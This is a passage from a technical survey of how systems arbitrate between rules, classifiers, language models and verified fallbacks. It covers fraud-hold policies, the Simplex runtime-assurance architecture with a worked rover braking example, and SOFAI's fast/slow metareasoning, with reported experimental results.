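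The outcome of each conflict depends on the four thresholds. Golding and Rosenbloom described an earlier version of the system in 1991, in *Improving Rule-Based Systems Through Case-Based Reasoning*, and Agre, another researcher working on rules and cases, objected that its thresholds were ad hoc. The 1995 account includes a procedure for setting them. It treats each stored case as a new problem and collects all the analogies that other cases suggest. An analogy is helpful if it would correct a wrong rule and harmful if it would make a right answer wrong. The procedure then looks for thresholds that accept as many helpful analogies and as few harmful ones as possible. To save time, it sets the thresholds one at a time instead of searching all combinations, and a person makes the final choice.

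This answers the objection only in part. In the insurance example, only one harmful analogy and 34 helpful ones were left when the procedure reached g₀. Almost any value up to 0.65 worked equally well, and Golding and Rosenbloom say they picked 0.50 somewhat arbitrarily. For surnames, the thresholds were too strict, and ANAPRON missed far more helpful analogies than it accepted harmful ones. The procedure also counts both kinds of mistake equally. That is reasonable for pronunciation, but a bank would want to give more weight to an analogy that releases a fraudulent payment.

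### Division by Competence

The catalogue by Handschuh and colleagues contains two current designs with a fixed order. One is Division by Competence, the design behind the admissions program described earlier. It works as follows:

1. The rule engine examines the case. If it derives a decision, the case is closed and no model runs.
2. If the result is unknown, or the rules conflict, a language model assesses the case and gives a reason.
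3. The case goes to a person with the model's assessment attached as a note. If the call to the model failed, the note says so.
4. The person decides.

The model comes last in this order because its assessment does not decide the outcome. Handschuh and colleagues also intend the rules to take over more of the work over time. If the model keeps giving the same answer to the same kind of case, that answer can become a draft rule, which a person may adopt once it has passed a set of checks. In a related test, a model drafted a rule from one sentence of written policy. All five runs ended with a rule that passed six hidden test cases, although the rule had to be repaired first in two of them. Turning a series of past assessments into a rule is probably harder, because nobody has written down the policy behind them.

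ANAPRON could have grown in a similar way by saving each successful temporary rule as a permanent exception. Golding and Rosenbloom decided against this because the temporary rules were so specific that most would rarely fire again.

For the customer's transfer, step 1 returns "unknown". The bank then runs its classifier in place of the language model and sends the output, 0.72, to an analyst as a note. It could also attach the similar past case. The analyst decides whether to release the money, and the record shows that a person made the decision because no rule applied.

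The amount of work this creates depends on how much the rules cover. If the bank handles 20,000 transfers a day, analysts receive 200 cases when the rules cover 99 per cent of transfers and 4,000 when the rules cover 80 per cent. Handschuh and colleagues recommend the design only where coverage is high but incomplete.

A greater weakness is that when a rule applies, its answer is final. ANAPRON's rules gave an answer for every name, and 44 per cent of those answers were unacceptable. The rules would never have returned "unknown" under Division by Competence, so the cases would never have run and accuracy would have stayed at 56 per cent. The design therefore suits rules that are correct by definition, such as a legal limit, better than rules of thumb. If the bank has a rule that releases all payments to existing payees, no other reasoner will check a payment to a payee whose account a fraudster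 has taken over.

Nobody has yet measured how well the design works. Handschuh and colleagues report only one demonstration run. They say a proper test should measure the share of cases passed on, the accuracy of the decisions made by rules, and the cost per decided case.

### Fail-Safe Union

The other design, the Fail-Safe Union, is the "strictest verdict wins" policy of the payment desk described earlier. Handschuh and colleagues compare it to access-control policies in which one applicable denial overrides any number of permissions. The procedure is:

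1. Rank the possible outcomes by caution: release = 0, hold = 1, block = 2.
2. Ask every reasoner for one of these verdicts.
3. Count a missing, failed or unreadable verdict as a hold.
4. Choose the verdict with the highest rank.
5. Record every reasoner that gave this verdict.

To use it, the bank first has to turn its scores into verdicts. Suppose a fraud score below 0.50 means release, 0.50 to 0.90 means hold, and anything higher means block. The customer's 0.72 then becomes a hold. The library's closest case was legitimate, so its verdict is release. The rule engine returned nothing, which counts as a hold.

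The same missing answer would cause trouble with ordinary payments. If the bank's rules only say when to hold or block, every payment that breaks no rule produces no verdict, and the union holds it. The catalogue's program avoids this with an explicit rule that releases a payment if the amount is within the limit and the payee is not blocked. Adding such a rule changes the record of the customer's transfer, though not the outcome:

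| Reasoner | Without a release rule | With a release rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rule engine | hold (no answer) | release |
| Classifier, 0.72 | hold | hold |
| Case library | release | release |
| Result | hold | hold |
| Recorded as deciding | rule engine and classifier | classifier |

With a fraud score of 0.10, the bank would still hold the transfer under the left-hand column but release it under the right-hand one. The release rule is an ordinary line in the program that someone can read and test, but the effect of leaving it out is easy to overlook.

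This order makes a new reasoner easier to test. Adding one can make an outcome stricter but never more lenient, so it cannot let through a payment that the old system would have stopped. Testers mainly have to check how many more legitimate payments the system now holds. This safety property depends on every branch of the program, and it fails if other code changes a verdict before the union is taken, as in the silent rule override described earlier. A new check also adds no protection if it is a "decorative check", one whose result no rule uses.

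The drawback is that false alarms accumulate. If each reasoner wrongly holds 2 per cent of legitimate payments, and their mistakes are independent, three reasoners together hold 1 − 0.98³ = 5.9 per cent and ten hold 18.3 per cent. One failed model also stops every release, so Handschuh and colleagues describe a variant, the rule floor, in which the system relies on the rules alone when the model fails. They recommend it where holding every payment would cost more than the improper payments the rules would miss, and advise recording that the model was absent.

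### The invoice test

The main evidence for this design comes from the invoice-paying agent described earlier. Using the union of model and code checks, the agent paid none of the 300 bad invoices in the first set and 29 of 600 in the blind set.

The union pays a bad invoice only if both the model and the code checks miss it. In the first set, the model alone missed 178 and the code checks alone missed 89, so if their mistakes had been independent, both would have missed about 53 (178 × 89 / 300). The same calculation gives 98 for the blind set. The actual numbers were much lower, so the two tended to miss different invoices. Handschuh and colleagues recommend the union in this situation. In their payment example, the rules contain the limits and the blocked accounts, while a model can recognise a message that pressures the clerk.

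The blind result is the better estimate for new invoices. Its error rate is 4.8 per cent, well above the range of 0 to 1.3 per cent that Handschuh and colleagues give for the first set. That range allows for chance in which invoices the test contained, but not for the possibility that the checks fitted the first set unusually well. The developers ran the blind set before they added further checks, so the finished system may have a lower error rate. Both results come from files in the entry's repository, and Handschuh and colleagues did not rerun the tests.

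Whether the union is worth its false alarms depends on how common bad invoices are. They made up 60 per cent of the first set, far more than a company would normally receive. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 invoices are bad. At the blind-set rates, the model alone would pay 56 of them and the union 5. At the false-alarm rates of the first set, the model alone would hold 99 legitimate invoices and the union about 347. The union would therefore prevent 51 wrong payments but add 248 needless holds, so it would be worth using if a wrong payment cost more than about five times as much as a needless hold. This ratio is very rough because the false-alarm rates rest on only seven legitimate invoices held by the union and two held by the model.

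### When the strictest verdict should not win

A Fail-Safe Union makes sense when a wrong release does much more harm than a wrong hold, and when somebody reviews the held payments. If nobody at the bank reviewed them, a hold would in effect be a refusal. The union also needs reasoners that detect different things. Two classifiers trained on the same data would miss many of the same frauds, and the second would mostly add false alarms.

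An outcome that looks cautious can be the harmful one. Handschuh and colleagues give the example of a withheld emergency call. If a system screens calls for pranks and any one reasoner can stop a call, a single reasoner that mistakes a real call for a prank can leave a patient without help. The designer could reverse the ranking so that any reasoner can send an ambulance, but prank calls would then occupy ambulances that other patients need.

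Other tasks have no cautious answer. When ANAPRON's rules and cases suggest different vowels for a name, neither vowel is the more cautious choice. The same is true of two diagnoses that call for different, dangerous treatments. Where both kinds of error are about equally bad, Handschuh and colleagues advise treating a disagreement as unclear and passing the case on, for example to a person. This avoids an arbitrary ranking but gives reviewers more work.

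### Comparisons with a language model alone

A simpler design is to write the rules into a language model's instructions and let the model decide everything. Handschuh and colleagues compared this design with hybrids that keep the rules separate, in a series of studies with designs and criteria fixed in advance. In most of these hybrids, the rules and the model did different parts of the job and did not give rival answers. The results are therefore relevant to whether the rules should be separate at all, but they don't test either order of precedence described above.

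The largest comparison used synthetic intake interviews with 4 to 96 questions. In the hybrid, the rules chose each question, one model phrased it, another judged whether the reply answered it, and the rules determined what came next. The model alone had to apply the same rules within the conversation. The table also includes two studies of reading documents:

| Task | Model alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
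| Interviews of up to 48 questions | at least 58 of 60 correct | 60 of 60 correct |
| Interviews of 64 questions | 39 of 60 correct | all correct |
| Interviews of 96 questions | 31 of 60 correct | all correct |
| Extracting facts with a small open model | 60% correct | 45% correct |
| Questions about 100 agreements | 0 of 6 complete lists correct | 10 of 10 questions correct |

Up to 48 questions, the difference in accuracy between the hybrid and the model alone was too small to measure. At 64 and 96 questions, the model alone made 50 errors, and Handschuh and colleagues classed 45 as unsafe. The model could reason before answering in these tests. Without reasoning, it got only 10 of 30 interviews right alone, but all 30 as part of the hybrid. The interview length at which the hybrid becomes more accurate therefore depends on the model, and a stronger model might handle longer interviews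 alone.

Handschuh and colleagues list four situations in which the model alone did as well as the hybrid or better. One is a task with few rules, like the shorter interviews. Another is an easy task for a strong model. In a review of five clean documents, the model alone was right in all 12 runs, took a third of the time, and cost 0.28 cents compared with 0.72 cents for the hybrid. In the long interviews, the hybrid was no cheaper once the provider's discount for repeated input was counted. In a test of simulated telephone triage, the model alone was more accurate until the developers corrected a fault in the hybrid.

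The remaining situation shows how a strict rule can make answers worse. The small open model had to support each extracted fact with an exact quotation, and a rule rejected any fact whose quotation did not appear in the document. The model often found the right fact but misquoted the document, so the rule rejected correct answers. Anyone who lets a rule overrule a model needs to measure how many right answers the rule rejects, as well as how many wrong ones.

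In the study of 100 agreements, spread over 376 documents, the model alone answered single questions correctly but never produced a complete list, such as all the agreements with a certain property. The hybrid used the model to extract facts from the documents and the rules to compile the lists. Extracting the facts cost a one-time 43.6 cents, while the model alone cost 1.2 cents per question, so the hybrid would be more expensive for someone with only a few simple questions.

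Most of these studies used synthetic material and one family of models, and all the hybrids ran on the researchers' own rule engine. The 64-question result is good evidence that long sets of rules can overload a model that applies them on its own, but a bank would have to test its own rules and model to find its break-even point.

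## Switching to a verified fallback

The Fail-Safe Union offers no guarantee, because it cannot help when every reasoner misses the problem. Engineers who build aircraft and robots use a design that does offer one, under certain assumptions. It pairs a capable but unverified controller with a simple, verified one, and a monitor switches to the verified controller while that controller can still keep the system safe. A controller is a reasoner whose answers are actions, such as how hard to brake, and the monitor is the arbiter.

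This design is called the Simplex architecture. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, set out the principle in the 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) describes the architecture as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Simplex is a form of runtime assurance, a family of methods that check a controller's actions during operation and override them if necessary.

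Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Its normal flight software was new and complex, while its second controller used Boeing 747 control laws that had been in service for over 25 years. The new software should keep the aircraft within the conditions the old control laws can handle.

The unverified controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how an F-16 student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn in May 2016 and the aircraft went into a dive. A system called Auto GCAS predicted a collision with the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

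### The recoverable region

A monitor that waits until a safety limit is broken acts too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car traveling at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall. It hasn't hit anything yet, but braking can't prevent the crash. The monitor therefore needs a definition of the recoverable region, the set of states from which the fallback controller can still keep the system safe.

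Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define it formally. Let s be the current state, f(s, a) the state that follows if the system takes action a, and b(s) the action the fallback would choose. The recoverable region R is the largest set of states with two properties:

1. R contains no unsafe state.
2. If s is in R, then f(s, b(s)) is in R too.

The monitor switches to the fallback if the next state, f(s, a), is outside R, where a is the action that the unverified controller proposes. If the outcome is uncertain, the monitor switches when any possible next state is outside R.

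### A braking example

Phan and colleagues tested their version on a simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s. Its fallback brakes at 1.6 m/s², so it needs v²/(2 × 1.6) metres to stop from speed v, which is 0.20 metres at top speed. They also required a gap of 0.20 metres to any obstacle and allowed 0.01 metres for what the sensors might miss. At top speed the fallback therefore needs 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.01 = 0.41 metres.

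The monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, which acts as its reaction time. The table applies their rule to a rover driving straight at a wall:

| Distance and speed now | Proposed action | Distance and speed after 0.1 s | Distance needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 m, 0.80 m/s | keep speed | 0.42 m, 0.80 m/s | 0.41 m | allow |
| 0.48 m, 0.80 m/s | keep speed | 0.40 m, 0.80 m/s | 0.41 m | switch |
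| 0.46 m, 0.64 m/s | keep speed | 0.40 m, 0.64 m/s | 0.34 m | allow |
| 0.46 m, 0.64 m/s | accelerate | 0.39 m, 0.80 m/s | 0.41 m | switch |

In the second row, the fallback brakes at once and stops 0.28 metres from the wall. The last two rows start from the same state and differ only in the proposed action. At top speed the rover covers 0.08 metres between checks, so the monitor has to switch at any distance below 0.49 metres. If it checked only every half second, it would have to switch below 0.81 metres.

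A reviewer can check any of these decisions afterwards by putting the recorded distance, speed and proposed action into the formula, without having to work out why the unverified controller proposed accelerating.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

If the system starts inside the recoverable region, it never reaches an unsafe state, whatever the unverified controller proposes. At each step, either the proposed action keeps the system inside the region or the monitor uses the fallback's action, which keeps it there by definition.

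This is why only the monitor and the fallback need verification. To find out whether the rover can hit a wall, a reviewer has to examine a braking rule, a comparison of two distances and the code that connects them to the brakes. The reviewer doesn't need to understand the neural network that normally drives. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers can also replace the main controller without repeating the safety proof. They still want some evidence that the main controller is safe, and see runtime assurance as an addition to it.

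The guarantee depends on several assumptions. Take a rover that is 0.41 metres from the wall at top speed, the closest it may get before the fallback has to brake:

- **The model of the system is correct.** If the floor is slippery and the brakes achieve only 0.7 m/s², the rover needs 0.46 metres to stop and hits the wall. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, in *RSimplex*, warn that physical failures can change how a system behaves, so that the original Simplex design no longer works.
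- **The sensors are right.** If they show 0.41 metres when the real distance is 0.16, the rover crashes because it needs 0.20.
- **There is enough time to switch.** A delay of 0.3 seconds uses up 0.24 metres. The remaining 0.17 are not enough.
- **The monitor and the fallback work as specified.** A reversed comparison in the monitor's code would let the dangerous actions through and block the safe ones.

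The 0.20-metre gap absorbs smaller errors. With half the expected braking power, for example, the rover would stop one centimetre from the wall.

Sensor failures can also make the fallback dangerous. Hobbs and colleagues note that with a faulty navigation system, Auto GCAS might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore checks the equipment it depends on and does not intervene if that equipment has failed. A second sensing program helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that learned components are prone to shared design faults, and it applies the Simplex idea to perception as well as control.

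The monitor and fallback also need protection from the software they supervise. Sha lists three properties to verify: faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple component, the simple component runs on time, and it works despite every fault the designers have planned for.

### Handing control back and retraining

In the original Simplex design, the fallback kept control after a switch until someone re-enabled the other controller by hand. Phan and colleagues wanted their rover to finish its journey, so they added a rule for switching back. The rover's neural network regains control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, which leaves room for several more steps at top speed. For other systems, they returned control if the network did not trigger another switch within a set number of simulated steps.

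They also retrained the network while the fallback was in control. At each step, the network still proposed an action, which the system simulated but did not carry out. If the action would have taken the system out of the recoverable region, the network received a large penalty. This retraining cannot weaken the guarantee, because the monitor still checks every action the retrained network proposes.

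The monitor switched to the fallback in 456 of 10,000 simulated journeys, which produced about 71,000 updates to the network. Phan and colleagues then compared the old and new networks on the same 1,000 starting positions, without the fallback. The number of journeys with an unrecoverable action fell from 100 to 8, and the number that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. The obstacles were in the same places in training and testing, so the gain may be smaller in a new environment.

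In a second test, on a simulated artificial pancreas, the fallback turned off the insulin pump. The researchers had deliberately undertrained the network, which proposed an unrecoverable dose in all 1,000 test runs at first and in none after 61 updates.

In a separate experiment with an inverted pendulum, networks trained only on the safe actions that replaced their mistakes still made an unrecoverable move in every one of 1,000 tests, while those that learned from penalised mistakes made none. A safety filter that keeps errors out of the training data can therefore leave the network as unsafe as before, which becomes a problem if someone later removes the filter.

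### Replacing the verified fallback with a stored plan

For many systems, nobody can prove in advance that a fallback is safe. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace that proof with checks during operation:

1. The main controller proposes an action.
2. An unverified fallback extends it into a complete plan that is meant to end in a permanently safe situation, such as a parked car.
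3. The monitor simulates the plan and checks every step.
4. If the plan is safe, the monitor stores it and carries out the first action.
5. If the plan is unsafe or the check takes too long, the monitor continues with the last plan it stored.

If the system starts with a plan that has passed the check, it will always have one. Reviewers now need to verify only the monitor, but the monitor is more complicated than a comparison of two distances. It also needs an accurate model of the system, and it will keep interrupting the main controller if its checks are too slow.

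Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated F-16s flying towards each other across a circle, with a required separation of 1,500 feet. The fallback was a set of neural networks intended for encounters between two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two come within 175 feet of each other, while the full design kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With fifteen, two aircraft collided under the networks alone, while the full design kept a separation of 1,500.5 feet. The full design also interfered less when there was no danger. In a test with four aircraft, the networks alone made large detours that kept the aircraft 5,342 feet apart, while the full design kept them 1,600 feet apart.

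### Recent tests on robots

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues tested a version with several fallback controllers on a path-following wheeled robot (*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, 2026). Before operation, they certified a recoverable region for each fallback under different conditions. They started from a small core in which the fallback provably corrects the robot's errors, then added nearby states that lead into the core. During operation, the monitor combines these results into a region that fits the current conditions, and it can switch from one fallback to another.

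The tests covered a mathematical simulation, a more realistic one, and a real robot whose main controller had learned by imitation. The robot stayed safe when the researchers introduced faults. The monitor took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than 10 per cent of the time between control actions. The guarantee depends on the worst-case time, which is almost 150 times the average.

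In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) focused on keeping the parts separate. They ran the neural network under an ordinary operating system and put the sensors, monitor and fallback in an isolated section of the same chip. The monitor can also switch to the fallback when the network's answer arrives late. The fallback prevented failures on a balancing pendulum and a rover. They calculated a recoverable region for the pendulum but set limits on speed and distance for the rover. They recommend such limits when it is hard to write equations that cover every unsafe situation. The limits are easier to set, but they don't prove that the fallback can recover.

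### How the design fails

A monitor can be too cautious, and one that rejects every action is safe but useless. Engineers usually certify a region smaller than the full set of recoverable states, because including a single unrecoverable state would break the guarantee. Jäger and colleagues explain that this makes the monitor switch too early, so the system makes less use of the better controller than it could.

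Too much caution in Auto GCAS would have led to deaths. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the developers decided that Auto GCAS should intervene only when less than 1.5 seconds remain before it would be too late to avoid the ground.

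Rapid switching is another problem. If the rover's network regained control as soon as the distance was acceptable, it might speed up, trigger the brakes and repeat the cycle. This can wear out equipment, and Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can make a system unstable even if each works well alone. The usual remedy is to hand back control at a greater distance than the one that triggers the fallback. The rover's fallback takes over at 0.49 metres and hands back control at 0.81 metres. Auto GCAS keeps control until the aircraft is clear of the ground.

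The most serious gap is a safety requirement that nobody wrote down, because a proof that the monitor follows its specification will not reveal the omission. The rover's proof covers collisions with fixed obstacles, so it would still hold if the rover stopped safely in front of a wall and blocked a fire exit. The developers of Auto GCAS put "do no harm" and "do not interfere" ahead of preventing collisions, and specified that it must not intervene during aerial refuelling or landing. Requirements can also conflict. An aircraft may have to enter a no-fly zone to avoid the ground, so someone has to decide beforehand which rule takes priority.

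### Why open-ended text is harder

A few measurable numbers describe a rover's state, and simple equations predict what braking will do. Engineers can define a collision and know an action that prevents it. Aircraft are more complicated, but their designers also have equations of motion and tested recovery manoeuvres.

Open-ended text has no accepted definition of a recoverable region. The relevant state would include what the reader believes and intends to do, which no sensor can measure, and no equation predicts how a sentence will change it. Refusing to answer, the apparent equivalent of braking, can harm someone who asks what to do after an overdose. A correction may also come too late if the reader has already followed bad advice.

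The argument does apply when a language model controls a machine. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes using such models for perception and planning, with a verified controller ready to take over. The recoverable region describes the machine's motion, so it doesn't matter that the planner works with text.

Some software tasks allow an even simpler check. In an example from Sha, a fast but unverified program sorts a list, while a verified component stops it from changing the items and checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, a slow, verified program sorts the list instead. This works because it is easy to check that a list is sorted. Checking whether a page of medical advice is sound, however, can be as hard as writing it.

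The bank is somewhere in between. Holding a transfer is a simple fallback, since the bank can still release the money later. But the monitor cannot calculate whether releasing it would be harmful, because that depends on whether the payee is a fraudster, which is what the reasoners disagree about. The bank could guarantee something narrower, such as that no customer sends more than 5,000 euros a day to new payees. The state is then the customer's total for the day, and the prediction adds the new transfer to it. If the customer had already sent 1,000 euros to another new payee that day, the monitor would hold her transfer of 4,200. If she had sent nothing, it would let the transfer through, even if the payee were a fraudster.

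## Calling the slow reasoner when the expected gain exceeds the cost

A Simplex monitor calls its second controller to prevent harm. An arbiter can also call a second reasoner because its answer would probably be better, provided the improvement is worth the extra time or money. Researchers call this kind of decision rational metareasoning. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave the standard account in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991), which treats thinking as an action with its own cost:

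value of thinking = E[U(a₁) − U(a₀)] − C

Here a₀ is the action the system would take now, and a₁ is the action it would take after more thought. U is the value of an action's outcome, E is the average over everything the thinking might reveal, and C is the cost of thinking, including the delay. The system should think further only if the result is positive.

Suppose the bank puts the chance of fraud at 10 per cent and would release the customer's transfer without a review. A reviewer who always recognises fraud would save 0.10 × 4,200 = 420 euros on average, so a review that costs 20 euros is worthwhile. If the bank would release the money whatever the reviewer found, the review would lose 20 euros because it could not change the decision.

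The formula is hard to calculate exactly because it requires the probability of each possible result of the thinking, what the system would do after each one, and whether that result would lead to more thinking. Often the only exact way to find the slow reasoner's output is to run it, and by then the system has already used the time and computation. Russell and Wefald therefore used approximations, such as valuing one further step of thinking as if the system had to act immediately afterward.

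### SOFAI's two checks

SOFAI (Slow and Fast AI) uses the system's own history to estimate the gain from calling the slow reasoner. Researchers at IBM and several universities developed it from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between quick intuition and slow deliberation.

The fast reasoner always runs first, using past experience to propose an answer with a confidence level. The arbiter then makes a quick, crude check that either accepts the answer or passes it to a second check. The second check compares the extra reward expected from the slow reasoner with the expected cost of running it. The slow reasoner runs only if the arbiter calls it. The comparison leaves out the cost of the fast answer because the fast reasoner has already run.

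*Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation* (Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) tested the design on a 9 by 9 grid. The system travels from a start cell to a goal, one move at a time. It loses 4 points for each move and 50 for each broken constraint, and gains 10 for reaching the goal. Constraints penalise certain cells, directions of movement and cell colours. One move in ten goes wrong and may end in a random neighbouring cell.

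With the thresholds from the reported experiment, the arbiter works like this:

1. The fast reasoner proposes a move and a confidence.
2. The arbiter accepts the move unless it finds a warning sign. There are three: the system has made no more than 200 moves from this cell, the reward so far divided by the usual reward at this cell is 0.8 or less, or the confidence is 0.4 or less.
3. If there is a warning sign and the slow reasoner has chosen at most one move from this cell before, the arbiter picks one of the two reasoners at random.
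4. Otherwise, it divides the slow reasoner's average time by the time remaining. The result is the cost.
5. It calls the slow reasoner if the cost is at most 1 and the extra expected reward, divided by the cost, is above a threshold of 0. If not, it accepts the fast move.

Suppose there is a warning sign, the slow reasoner usually takes 4 seconds, and 10 seconds remain. The cost is 4/10 = 0.4. According to the system's records, the fast reasoner's move has an expected reward of −50, and the slow reasoner's moves from this cell have an expected reward of −30. The gain is 20. Dividing it by the cost gives 50, which is above 0, so the arbiter calls the slow reasoner. With 3 seconds left, the cost would be 4/3 = 1.33, and the arbiter would accept the fast move.

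With a threshold of 0, any positive gain was large enough to call the slow reasoner, even a tenth of a point, because dividing a positive gain by a positive cost always gives a positive number. The cost therefore served only as a time limit in this experiment. A threshold of 60 would have reversed the decision in the example.

A 2025 version of the test, in *Fast, slow, and metacognitive thinking in AI* (Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues), replaces the division with a direct comparison, in which the gain must be at least as large as the cost. As printed, the test compares a gain of 20 points with a cost of 0.4 of the remaining time, so the cost would again seldom matter. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence* (Fabiano, Ganapini and colleagues, 2025) explains that the system first rescales the gain to make the two comparable. Somebody has to choose that scale,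 which determines how many points of gain justify a second of delay.

### A warning sign that fails with negative rewards

The second warning sign is supposed to catch a journey that is going worse than usual. With positive rewards it would work, since 60 points where the system usually has 100 gives a ratio of 0.6. But on the grid the running total is negative from the first move on. The 2025 version drops the ratio and warns if the reward so far is less than 0.95 times the average. The table applies both tests at a cell where the average is −100:

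| Reward so far | Ratio | 2022 test (0.8 or less) | 2025 test (below −95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −60, better than usual | 0.6 | warning | no warning |
| −100, as usual | 1.0 | no warning | warning |
| −150, worse than usual | 1.5 | no warning | warning |

As printed, the 2022 test triggers a warning for good journeys instead of bad ones. The 2025 test has the right direction, but its tolerance factor of 0.95 has the wrong effect. The factor was meant to prevent warnings for journeys slightly worse than average, but with it even an average journey triggers one.

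The reported results don't fit the printed test either. Lowering the factor from 0.95 to 0.5 should make warnings more common, because a journey would then need a total of −50 or better to avoid one. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues report the opposite. With one of their fast reasoners, the slow reasoner's share of moves fell from 25 to 13 per cent. The old ratio would produce that trend, so the program may differ from the printed algorithm. Even in a rule this short, the mistake is easy to miss until someone tries realistic numbers. The code is public, and a reviewer would have to read it to find out what the arbiter did.

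### Results on the grid

The slow reasoner in these experiments follows a psychological model of human choice and is not symbolic. In this model, attention switches between reaching the goal and respecting the constraints, and preferences for each move add up until one move passes a threshold. The scores it weighs come from earlier reinforcement learning on the same grid, so the slow reasoner starts with knowledge that the fast reasoner has to gather move by move.

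In the 2025 experiment, the system made 500 journeys on each of ten random grids. The fast reasoner chose the move with the best record:

| Reasoner | Moves per journey | Reward | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast alone | 21.6 | −622 | 26 ms |
| Slow alone | 11.5 | −208 | 236 ms |
| SOFAI | 16.3 | −156 | 100 ms |

SOFAI had the best average reward, but it took longer routes than the slow reasoner and more time than the fast one. It did even better, with a reward of −122 in 70 milliseconds, when the fast reasoner made a quarter of its choices at random. Without randomness, the fast reasoner could get stuck in a loop.

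The 2025 version also has a setting called risk aversion. The first check sends a proposal to the second check if either the fast reasoner's confidence or its past share of moves without a violation is at or below this setting. At 1, every proposal goes to the second check. Raising the setting from 0 to 1 increased the slow reasoner's share of moves from 22 to 34 per cent and cut violations from 1.75 to 0.94 per journey.

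It is less clear how well the arbiter works with a bad fast reasoner. When the fast reasoner chose all its moves at random, SOFAI scored −213 in the main experiment, close to the slow reasoner's −208. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues conclude that the arbiter adapts to the quality of the fast reasoner. But in separate tests in the same article, also with four penalised directions, SOFAI scored −1,064 with a random fast reasoner, while the slow reasoner alone scored −158. The arbiter called the slow reasoner for only 24 per cent of moves. A lower risk aversion in these tests might explain the difference.

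### The drift from slow to fast

The system uses the slow reasoner less as it gains experience. In the 2022 experiment, which ran for 1,000 journeys, the slow reasoner made most of the moves at first, and the fast one made most of them after about 450 journeys. In the 2025 experiment, this change came after about 150. The records fill with the slow reasoner's moves, and the fast reasoner repeats the ones that worked best. Rewards did not fall overall, although Ganapini and colleagues found that late in the experiment the fast reasoner's average move was still worse than the slow one's.

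This is a problem for anyone who tests the system only once. A test during the first 100 journeys mostly examines the slow reasoner, but after journey 450 most moves come from the fast one, even if nobody has changed the program. A reviewer can look at how the slow reasoner weighed the goal against the constraints for an early move, but can see from the records of a late move only that it had the best results from that cell.

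Past results can also be out of date. Suppose one move has averaged a reward of −10 over 200 attempts and the alternative has averaged −20. A new constraint then lowers the first move's reward to −60. If the fast reasoner goes by averages alone, it will make the first move 50 more times before the two averages are equal. The slow reasoner will avoid the move as soon as someone updates its scores.

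The same could happen at the bank. Analysts might decide whether to release the first few hundred transfers to new payees, and the system might then use the case library to release similar ones without consulting an analyst. The library would contain the analysts' decisions, but not the phone call that made one analyst suspicious.

SOFAI has a partial remedy called reflection. After every 25 journeys, the system takes the most recent fifth of its stored journeys, keeps each one up to the first fast move, and has the slow reasoner redo the rest in simulation. If the slow reasoner does better, the arbiter should call it more often. The formula printed in 2025 subtracts the scores in the wrong order, which would make the arbiter call it less often. The bank could similarly give analysts a regular sample of the transfers that the library had released.

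A log would at least let reviewers see any drift in how often the system uses each solver. In IBM's *Can AI learn to second-guess itself?*, Francesca Rossi, one of SOFAI's developers, says that people can audit SOFAI's decisions and trace which solvers it used. Reviewers could track how often each solver is used and repeat their tests when the proportions change.

### Planning with symbolic planners

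The reasoners in SOFAI's planning tests were of different kinds. In *Fast and Slow Planning*, Fabiano, Horesh and colleagues (2023) used symbolic planners as slow reasoners. One fast reasoner was a case library that reused the plan from the most similar earlier problem, and another was Plansformer, a language model trained on planning problems.

On 700 block-stacking problems with a limit of 60 seconds each, the planner Fast Downward solved 586 alone and 671 together with Plansformer. On 240 problems involving what several agents know about a hidden coin, a specialised planner solved 149 alone and 222 with the case library. "Solved" meant only that the plan achieved at least half of the goals. Reusing a random earlier plan raised the second result from 149 to 181, so part of the improvement probably comes from this lenient standard.

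Using the fast reasoner too often can also reduce the number of problems the system solves. On the coin problems, a version that combined two similarity measures accepted 115 fast plans instead of 86, but solved only 197 problems. Fabiano and colleagues attribute this to the slow planner having fewer chances to add new plans to the library.

The 2025 article by Fabiano and colleagues has a stricter test, with 100 problems in each of six domains. The arbiter simulated Plansformer's plan and called the symbolic planner if the plan missed a goal and there was enough time. It didn't have to estimate a gain, because an incorrect plan was of no use. The averages were:

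| Planner | Time | Correct plans | Shortest possible plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plansformer | 2.21 s | 71% | 68% |
| Fast Downward | 17.07 s | 76% | 76% |
| LPG | 0.66 s | 100% | 46% |
| Plansformer, then Fast Downward | 8.72 s | 84% | 81% |
| Plansformer, then LPG | 2.44 s | 100% | 76% |

Combining Plansformer with Fast Downward did better than Fast Downward alone on every measure. LPG, another symbolic planner, was also paired with Plansformer as the slow reasoner, but it solved every problem by itself and was more than three times as fast as Plansformer. Running Plansformer first was slower than using LPG alone and did not give correct plans more often, though the combined system's plans were shorter.

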